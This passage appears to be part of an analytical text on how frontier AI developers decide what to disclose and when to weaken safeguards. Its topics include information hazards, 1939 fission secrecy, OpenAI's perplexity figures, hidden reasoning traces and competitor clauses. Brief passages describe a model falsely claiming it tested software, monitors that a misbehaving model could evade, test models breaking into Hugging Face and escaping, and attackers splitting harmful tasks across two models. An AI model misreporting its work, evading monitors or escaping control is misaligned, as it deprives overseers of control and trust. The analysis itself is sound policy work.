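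Now suppose that society can build a complete defence within six months. The open model then does at most 360 units of harm, so it is worth 336 − 360*p*, which is more than the controlled model is worth at every value of *p*. Two people who agree about how likely a model is to be dangerous can therefore disagree about releasing its weights if one expects defences sooner than the other does.

How long a developer should wait before releasing a model may depend on the danger it poses. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can let defenders use it first and publish the weights once they have patched their systems, although some old machines will never be patched. Knowledge that helps someone make a new pathogen is harder to defend against, since a vaccine takes time to develop and then has to reach billions of people. A developer could reasonably wait a few months before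 publishing the weights of a model that finds software flaws, and much longer for one that could help make a pathogen, even if a rival is likely to publish something similar.

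## Deciding what to disclose

A developer that withholds a model can still help its rivals by explaining how it trained the model, or help attackers by explaining what the model found. But withholding information can also do harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research, then campaigned to cast doubt on the evidence.

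The public and competitors usually want different information from the same announcement. If a model can break into banks' computer systems, the banks need to know that it can, and roughly when others will have a similar model. A competitor would much rather know which data and training methods produced the skill. So a developer can often tell the public what it needs to know without telling competitors much, though some useful information nearly always reaches them.

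### Bostrom's information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without the details. For example, once people have seen that a nuclear bomb is possible, a capable group may work out how to build one, and the demonstration makes the attempt more attractive. An AI developer creates this kind of hazard when it demonstrates a capability, even if it doesn't reveal the method.

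Even facts that anyone can look up may create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, so a list of the most effective ones saves a long search. A safety report that ranks a model's most dangerous skills could shorten that search. Clumsy secrecy also attracts attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

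Bostrom also lists competitiveness hazards, in which a rival gets stronger by learning something. A developer that cites "information hazards" as its reason for keeping quiet may mean this kind, although losing customers to a rival is not in itself a danger to the public.

Bostrom's discussion of military research adds a reason to think about secrecy before making a discovery. He raises the possibility that a country can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. Inventing new generations faster would then give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without widening the country's lead. If AI methods leak in the same way, a leading developer cannot rely on secrecy to keep its fastest-moving research from rivals.

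### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed assessing research that people could misuse by asking whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders more. They say the answer depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing anyway.

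In a simplified calculation, suppose a finding would cause 100 units of harm if attackers had it and nobody had prepared. Let *i* be the chance that attackers find it by themselves, and *f* the share of the harm that defenders can prevent once they know. The expected harm is 100*i* if the developer stays silent and 100(1 − *f*) if it publishes, so publication is better when *f* is greater than 1 − *i*. If *i* is 60% and defenders can prevent half the harm, the expected harm is 60 units with silence and 50 with publication. If defenders can prevent only a tenth, the expected harm from publication rises to 90 units.

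Telling only the defenders would be better than either. If they can prevent half the harm, the expected harm falls to 0.6 × 50 = 30. If a private warning reaches fewer of them and they prevent only 30% of the harm, the expected harm is 42, which is still less than from publishing. Private warnings stop making sense when the defenders are too numerous or too scattered to reach quietly, or when one of them is likely to leak the finding.

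Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against borrowing their disclosure rules from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because the maker can send a fix to everyone who uses the program. Nobody can send a fix to everyone who might believe a convincing fake voice on the telephone. A rule of publishing after a fixed delay therefore suits browser flaws found by a model much better than new methods of fraud.

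### The fission secret of 1939–40

Physicists tried voluntary secrecy among competitors in early 1939, soon after German chemists had split the uranium atom. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes their choice between keeping to a tradition of open inquiry and keeping quiet about a discovery that threatened to revolutionise warfare. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss such results only in private. Enrico Fermi, who was studying uranium at the same university as Szilard, thought a chain reaction unlikely. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume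 the worst and take precautions.

On March 3, Szilard and a colleague detected the neutrons. Szilard and Fermi sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to put their results on record, but asked the editor to delay printing them. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused, apparently because one American letter had already appeared. His team had reported neutrons in March, and in April it published an estimate of how many each split nucleus released. The Americans gave up and published too. By the end of April, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had separately alerted the German government to the possible uses of uranium.

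Secrecy worked better the following year. Fermi found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. When Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, Fermi lost his temper but held the result back. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same property, probably with impure graphite, got more than twice Fermi's value and concluded that graphite would not work. He had no published figure to check his own against, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much his mistake mattered. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

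Frontier developers would have to agree on secrecy with the companies they want to keep secrets from, whereas the physicists feared a common enemy. A physicist could protect his claim to a discovery by sending a journal a dated manuscript, but a company that waits has no similar way to protect its revenue. A company that sells a model shows every customer what the model can do, while outsiders could not see the physicists' few secret measurements. Secrecy about a model can also deprive users of information about a product they rely on, which was not a concern in 1939. In both cases, though, one refusal was enough to end the restraint, as when two students published their copy of GPT-2.

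### Defaults for six kinds of information

These arguments support different defaults for different kinds of information, and the right audience is often somewhere between nobody and everybody.

| Information | What a rival gains | What outsiders need | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Often a great deal, because it can skip failed experiments | Mainly the sources of the data | Keep methods confidential, summarise data sources publicly, open both to auditors where safety depends on them |
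| Capability levels | A target and a reason to hurry | Time to prepare | Publish in general terms, give regulators details that would reveal research plans |
| Dangerous findings | Little, though attackers may gain a lot | A repair or a warning | Tell those who can fix the problem first, publish details once they have, or never if no defence is possible |
| Safety techniques | Lower costs and a safer product | Evidence that the techniques work | Share general methods widely, and details that attackers could exploit only with auditors and trusted developers |
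| Incidents | Lessons, and an opportunity to embarrass the developer | Protection and an explanation | Tell victims at once, then regulators and developers with the same weakness, then the public |
| Internal use | Hints about research plans | Warning of risks inside the company | Publish a summary, give auditors the details |

Companies usually object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues answer that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive information to a government that keeps it secure. They think companies are still so far from the best available balance that they could reveal more while giving up little. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about measures to reduce risks and 15% for transparency about the effects of models after release.

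A developer doesn't always know what its rivals know, and it has an incentive to call everything a secret. A regulator that receives confidential reports from several developers can judge better, because it can see which supposed secrets they all already know.

Training data is a harder case because outsiders need to know about its faults, but rivals can use almost any detail. Brodsky reports in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’* that OpenAI began closing off its research in early 2019, and that sharing datasets fell out of favour as companies competed harder. He also describes how Stanford researchers found thousands of cases of verified or suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of images, years after developers had begun training image generators on it. Outside auditors can check a company's private data this way only if the company gives them access.

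### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that frontier developers usually treat as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki showed how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict data they were not trained on. The figures measure the results of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Later stages teach the model to use what it has learned.

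The measure is perplexity. If a model reads *N* tokens and gives each correct token *x*<sub>t</sub> the probability *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) on the basis of the tokens before it, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The third column of the table converts OpenAI's figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

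| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | 47% | answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
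| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | unknown |

The Free Press Journal reports that the test data came from OpenAI's internal codebase, and that Pachocki expects more surprising abilities in the last range but does not know what they will be. He believes perplexity will remain informative as other tests become too easy.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this, and he wanted a common scientific basis for pacing development, including limits that all developers would observe. The figures show both the public and rivals that improvement in OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026 after years of slow progress, though they don't show how OpenAI did it. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because a company that had given up on large gains from pretraining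 may now try again.

Most of the objections are about comparing developers' models. Developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a file of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another divides it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.95. The second model predicted the file better, because its total loss is 190 against 200, even though its loss per token is higher. Reporting loss per character fixes this, but the test data would still differ. OpenAI is unlikely to give rivals its private code, and code that rivals had trained on would no longer be a fair test. An independent body could keep a secret collection of fresh text and run every developer's model on it.

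PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. This limits what both rivals and the public learn, because a competitor can't easily tell from OpenAI's 0.76 whether it is ahead or behind.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can have a better perplexity score if it is more confident. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on nine questions and 40% on one, so it gets nine right. The second gives the correct answer 90% on eight questions and 30% on two, so it gets eight right. The second model has the better (lower) log-perplexity, 0.33 against 0.55.

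Perplexity also does not reflect changes made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes in Mint's *Explained* that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the score. He adds that some of the data is inherently unpredictable, so the score has an unknown floor. Small improvements near that floor may represent large gains in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test data.

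Mowshowitz still wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores, even if nobody can compare them at first, because the trend within one company's models is informative on its own. That seems right, as long as readers take a flat trend as a sign of slow pretraining and not of slow progress. If they did publish, it would also be a good example of developers copying a competitor's disclosure practice. Soon after OpenAI's post, Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other developers.

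### Hiding how a model reasons

OpenAI, by contrast, withholds its models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers. When the company launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the trace. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning. Google and Anthropic later adopted summaries too.

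Reasoning traces are far more useful to a distiller than a perplexity score, because a student model can learn from them how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. The Chinese developer DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, which made them much better at mathematics. R1 displayed its traces in full, so others could do the same.

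Hiding traces also deprives outsiders of evidence. Suppose a model tells a user that it has tested some software when it has not. The trace may show whether it misunderstood the task, forgot a step or planned to hide the failure. A summary written by another model may leave out the passage a researcher needs. Traces are incomplete too, since models can reach an answer for reasons they never write down. Publishing them could make this worse, because a company would be tempted to train its models to write reasoning that looks good to customers.

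A developer therefore has good reason not to show every trace to every user, but that doesn't justify hiding traces from everyone. An auditor can learn a lot from a few thousand traces, far fewer than the millions of exchanges collected in the distillation campaigns against Claude. The developer could publish a random sample and let independent researchers read more under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could also check whether the summaries accurately reflect the traces.

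### Models at work inside the company

Outsiders know least about the models that a company uses for its own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that perform "privileged" tasks, such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety research. It also covers models that customers can use, because a public model may have far more power inside the company. A faulty or compromised model in such a role could distort safety research or poison the data that trains its successor.

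They propose disclosures about such models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and give priority to four that they think would help most at little cost to the company:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards it applies to the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

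The share of changes that people review is useful to disclose and reveals little to rivals. If it falls from 90% in one quarter to 30% in the next, outsiders learn that the company is handing over control, but rivals learn nothing about the changes. Charnock and colleagues want a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days, because reports tied to product launches would miss work that doesn't contribute to a particular product.

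They are more cautious about disclosing how computing power is used, because if a developer reveals that it has moved much of its capacity to internal research, rivals may feel compelled to do the same. They suggest a rough public summary, or a confidential report to regulators if even a summary might speed up the race. They also worry that a company could point to a competitor's weaker governance as a reason not to improve its own.

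They say that a developer can usually describe the methods that shape a model's behaviour safely, but that describing the monitors and filters that catch violations could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade them. They give a good example of why outsiders should still examine the monitors. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

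Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify a company's report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. The record could expose them only if someone eventually learned what had happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models, which is better protection because it lets an outsider compare a company's claims with the models themselves.

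### Sharing safety techniques and warnings with rivals

Whether a developer is obliged to share its safety techniques with rivals depends partly on how many people those rivals put at risk. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident this year, and one of them invents a technique that halves that risk. If it keeps the technique to itself, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.10 to 0.09. If it shares the technique and everyone uses it, the number falls to 0.05, so four-fifths of the possible reduction comes from sharing.

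Several ethical standards support sharing safety methods. An accident could hurt people who are not customers of any AI company, so Heath would not want developers to compete by leaving those people at risk. Doctors who find a safer way to operate have a professional duty to tell other doctors. Companies sometimes share safety improvements too. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use its patent.

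One argument against a general duty to share safety techniques is that many of them also make a model more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted. In the example above, rivals that received the technique might deploy their models more widely. If this doubled their exposure to accidents, it would cancel the whole benefit of sharing. Companies may also invest less in safety research if competitors get the results for free, though a developer could charge a reasonable fee. Some techniques also stop working once attackers know the details.

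The duty to share a safety technique is therefore strongest when the technique prevents serious harm to outsiders, adds little to a model's capabilities and still works once it is public. This will be uncomfortable for a developer that advertises safety as a reason to buy its product. The developer may compete on how well it applies a technique, but it is harder to justify withholding one that would protect people from a rival's model just to make its own product look better.

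A developer's duty to warn others is stronger than its duty to teach them. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on several companies' models. A developer that discovers one and quietly fixes only its own model leaves users of the other affected models exposed. It can warn the other developers privately, give them time to respond and publish later. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about such weaknesses and threats. But the same jailbreak may also work on models from developers outside the group, and the people it endangers are just as entitled to protection.

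Incidents call for a similar order. When a developer's model breaks into another company, as OpenAI's test models did at Hugging Face, the victim needs technical details immediately to find out what the model took or changed. Other developers need to know how the model escaped so they can check their own systems. The public needs to hear promptly about anything that affects its safety, but a full account can come a little later.

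Companies may report more mistakes if they don't have to publish each one immediately. Bommasani and colleagues cite the American aviation system, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports for the regulator. A similar system for AI could remove companies' names and share the lessons. Bommasani and colleagues warn that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, and that such systems work best when those who report share an interest in reducing the danger. Developers share an interest in preventing AI escapes, but much less of one in admitting that they launched a product too early. Anonymous reports also don't show customers which company has the most accidents, so they can't replace public reports of serious accidents.

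### Safety secrets and commercial secrets

Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. In early 2023, Google decided that its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. That March, OpenAI withheld the size, data and training method of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that openness would be a bad idea because AGI would be extremely potent.

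When a company withholds information for safety reasons, one useful test is whether disclosing it to an auditor would cause the harm the company says it fears. A company that hides the details of a filter so that attackers can't learn to evade it can still show those details to an auditor. If it refuses, the danger from attackers doesn't explain the refusal. Anthropic, for example, could have told customers that Fable 5's hidden safeguards existed and shown only an auditor how they worked.

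A company that passes this test may still have a commercial motive, because confidentiality protects trade secrets as well as dangerous information. Its other choices are better evidence of its motive. It is probably protecting its business if it gives the details to paying partners but not to independent researchers, or if it publishes good test results but withholds equally detailed bad ones as sensitive. A commercial reason can be legitimate, but the company shouldn't claim the extra deference people give to safety reasons.

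Some information is too dangerous to share even with most auditors. A company that fears its model can design a pathogen should not send the design to several evaluators. It could instead let one qualified person inspect the evidence on its premises, or have the evaluators test the model on a harmless substitute. An auditor may also have poor security or later join a rival, so the company may reasonably require secure facilities and bar auditors from working for rivals for a time.

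The date on which secrecy ends can also help show whether its purpose was safety or competitive advantage. A developer that hides a software flaw for safety can publish it once users have installed the fix, whether or not its own product is ready. Google's 2023 policy instead let researchers publish their findings once the company had been able to use them, which would not have made a dangerous finding any safer to publish.

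## Setting safeguards when a competitor's are weaker

A developer may learn from a rival's disclosures, or by using its product, that the rival offers a similar model with much weaker safeguards. People blocked by the developer's filters can then get the same help elsewhere, while the developer still has to pay for the filters. Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 added about 20% to the computing power it needed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

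Several developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. They justify this by comparing the risk from their own model with the risk the competitor has already created, so the justification depends largely on whether that is the right comparison.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a baseline, is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, the total danger. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the total from past cases, but testers can give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and see how much it helps.

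The answer depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, releasing a new model with weak safeguards would make the chance of a major biological attack 3.1%.

| Baseline | Chance of an attack at the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 1.0% | 2.1 points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 1.2% | 1.9 points |
| The developer's previous model | 1.6% | 1.5 points |
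| A rival's poorly protected model | 3.0% | 0.1 points |

Developers mostly use fixed baselines to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that for biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline, in a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons. A rival's carelessness doesn't change any of these baselines. But if a developer compares its model with a rival's, the marginal risk of its own model shrinks as the rival's gets more dangerous.

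This use of marginal risk is unusual outside AI, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so it compares new systems with good ones. An airline could hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that another airline had killed more passengers. The closest parallel the brief finds is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

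### The clauses compared

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* directly addressed the case of a careless competitor. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and Meta's first framework included the comparison with competitors in their ordinary assessments.

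| Developer and date | What the text allowed | Conditions | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lowering required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's own models, and press the US government to regulate | The clause is no longer in the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February |
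| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards in one area of risk if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful increase in risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share supporting information | OpenAI announced a rewrite in August but was still applying the framework in September |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adjusting security levels for a model | The model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security | Version 3.1 appeared in April, so the wording may have changed |
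| Meta, February 2025 | Rating a model below the critical threshold | The catastrophe in question could happen without that particular model | A new framework replaced this one in April, so the test may have changed |

Anthropic's clause had broadened over time. Its first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only after consulting the government. From October 2024, the clause required only that another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent measures and posed a serious risk.

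OpenAI set the most conditions, but Fortune (2025) reported that its clause still attracted criticism when it appeared. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes at the frontier and promised to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed before acting. The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer, so it cannot copy the weakest safeguards exactly. But a slightly better filter would meet that requirement, so OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards greatly if the rival has almost no protection.

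Under Meta's test, a dangerous model could get a lower risk rating because a similar one already existed. A model met the critical threshold only if it was "uniquely enabling", meaning that a given catastrophe would not happen without it. If two models could each help someone build the same weapon, neither would be uniquely enabling, even though two such models are at least as dangerous as one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test.

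The 2026 revisions went in different directions. Anthropic replaced its clause as part of a broader move to conditional commitments. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must now publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how this affected its decision. If the comparison is a major part of the justification, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This makes the argument more visible and gives more people a chance to reject it. But Anthropic also stopped promising to keep its own risk acceptable whatever other developers do, so the removal of the old clause doesn't mean that rivals matter less to its decisions.

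OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, has no competitor clause, but OpenAI said it would keep using the older Preparedness Framework alongside it. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI still relied on the Preparedness Framework when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*.

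The changes at Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to assess. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised some security standards, but an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's new framework as significantly more rigorous than the old one.

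Anthropic fears that careful developers will pause while careless ones continue, but its July 2026 policy says this had not yet happened. Neither that policy nor OpenAI's new governance framework mentions either company using its clause. OpenAI would have to announce any use, but if a company compares itself with rivals in every assessment, outsiders might never learn that the comparison had led to weaker protection.

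### The case for weakening safeguards

The best argument for competitor clauses is that a safeguard can be expensive and protect nobody. Suppose a filter blocks questions about finding flaws in software. It hinders many honest programmers, while anyone with bad intentions can get the same answers from a rival's model within minutes. A developer that keeps the filter just to look responsible is spending money that could go towards repairing vulnerable software, which would protect people from misuse of either model.

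The second part of the argument is that if safeguards slow down only the companies that adopt them, the companies that skip them get ahead. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said in December that it had paused training of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

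This argument is a better reason to drop a useless safeguard than an expensive one. It is a version of the replaceability argument, so it works only to the extent that the rival would cause the same harm anyway. A careful company that weakens its safeguards to keep its lead also makes that lead less valuable to everyone else, because the company is now less careful. Strong safeguards can also be good for business, so a developer that counts only their costs will give them up too easily. Williams and colleagues point out that strong safeguards can attract customers and staff, give a company more influence over future regulation and protect its reputation after an incident.

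### What a developer would have to know

Before weakening its safeguards, a developer would have to establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues examine each of these conditions and conclude that developers may often lack the information they need.

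Developers struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections before it knew whether the model needed them, because it could not determine this from tests in time. A rival's capabilities are harder to judge, since the rival's published scores may come from different tests or overstate the model's abilities. A developer that overestimates the rival's model could weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

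A developer can't easily confirm that a rival lacks a safeguard, because many safeguards are invisible to users. A tester who gets a dangerous answer might conclude that the model is unprotected, even if the rival's monitors flag the conversation and its staff close the account the next day. Rivals also keep some protections secret, and two companies can achieve equally good results with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure someone else's reliably. Companies can help with part of this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but a careless rival has little reason to agree.

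A developer that judged the rival correctly would still have to predict the effect of its own change. It would need to decide how large an increase in total risk counts as meaningful, then work out which safeguards it could weaken and by how much. The 2025 clauses don't explain how to do either. OpenAI's refers to a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's described the company's own contribution as "small", but neither gives a number.

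If a developer has an 80% chance of being right about each of the three points, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. The errors probably aren't independent, because a company that wants to save money or launch sooner has a reason to overestimate the rival's capabilities, underestimate the rival's safeguards and dismiss the effect of weakening its own.

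### When attackers have another model to use

Even if the developer has judged the rival correctly, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from having both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

An attacker may not know which model is most useful for a crime, because companies don't usually advertise this. Many people would start with a famous product they already use and give up if it refused. Switching can also take some skill, particularly if the alternative is an open model the attacker has to run on rented computers. When Zhipu's staff found Fable too well protected, they quickly turned to other American models, but they were professionals who knew the market. Their case supports the competitor clauses where attackers are skilled,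 but it is much weaker evidence about amateurs.

The third condition matters even for skilled attackers. *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested it by splitting harmful tasks between two models. A capable model with good safeguards did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards did the easy but plainly harmful ones. In some experiments a person divided the task. In others, the weak model wrote innocent-looking questions for the strong one and then used the answers. The combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did alone.

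Once a model that will do the plainly harmful parts of a task is available, a more capable model's innocent-looking answers become more useful to an attacker. This undermines the practice of testing each model separately and declaring it safe, and it gives a developer a reason to respond to a careless rival by strengthening its own safeguards. The developer could look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests instead of judging each request by itself. This would be difficult, because a criminal's ordinary programming questions may look just like everybody else's.

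To see how the conditions affect the total, suppose that 100 people a year try to use AI for a serious attack. If the developer keeps its safeguards, 90 of them switch to the rival's model, where each has a 5% chance of success, and the other 10 give up.

| The developer's choice | Expected successful attacks | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its safeguards | 90 × 5% = 4.5 | |
| Drop them, if using both models gives no advantage | 100 × 5% = 5.0 | 11% |
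| Drop them, if using both models raises the chance of success to 7% | 90 × 7% + 10 × 5% = 6.8 | 51% |

In the last case, dropping the safeguards increases attacks by half, even though nine in ten attackers have an alternative. The figures are invented, and the increase could be close to zero if fewer people gave up and combining models brought no benefit. Williams and colleagues don't measure how often their conditions fail, but they show that a developer can't assume that dropping safeguards leaves the risk unchanged just because another dangerous model exists.

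### Why accidents and loss of control add up

The reasoning behind competitor clauses applies much less well to accidents than to misuse, because the victims of accidents usually aren't looking for a more dangerous model. Bad medical advice from one chatbot doesn't make another chatbot's users any safer.

Suppose health advice from a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year. A rival with no safeguards has 50 million users, so it harms 50 people. The developer has 200 million users and safeguards that prevent 90% of such harm, so it harms 20. If the developer drops its safeguards because the rival has none, it harms 200 people and the total rises from 70 to 250. Williams and colleagues give similar examples of risks that increase with the number of users, including chatbots that assist suicide attempts or worsen a person's mental illness. They expect AI's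 wider effects on society to grow with use as well.

Loss of control can be worse because a single failure could affect everyone. If each of two models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.01)² = 1.99%

If two models each carry an independent 1% risk, the second adds almost as much risk as the first. Safeguards that cut the second model's risk to 0.1% would lower the combined risk from 1.99% to 1.10%, so they are still useful when the rival's model stays at 1%. Ten independent models at 1% each would carry a combined risk of about 9.6%.

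The 1.99% figure assumes that the two models fail independently. Models trained in similar ways might share a flaw and fail in the same circumstances, and distillation may make this overlap more common. If the two models could only fail together, the combined chance would still be 1%. One model's failure could also make another's more likely. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, or accidentally amplify each other's harmful behaviour, which could raise the combined chance above 1.99%. A developer claiming that its model adds no risk of this kind would have to show that the failures overlap almost completely.

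### How small reductions accumulate

Competitor clauses can lower standards across an industry even if every developer assesses its rivals correctly. Suppose five developers act one after another, and each accepts a 10% increase in the current total risk because it considers an increase of that size marginal. Together they raise the risk by

1.1⁵ − 1 = 61%

If five developers weaken their safeguards in turn, each can truthfully say that it added only 10% to the risk it found. After three more such steps, the risk would be more than double its original level. The developers could prevent this by agreeing that total risk must not rise more than 10% above its starting level. The first reduction would then use up the whole allowance, and the other four developers would have to keep their safeguards. But no developer can apply this limit alone, because it needs to know what the others have already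 done.

Standards can also fall suddenly. If every developer is allowed to lower its safeguards in response to the weakest on the market, one careless company can set off reductions at all the others. For example, four companies might score 90 out of 100 for protection when a fifth drops to 30. A rule like OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective would let all four drop to 31, if they also convinced themselves that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk. Together, these cuts would remove most of the protection in the market.

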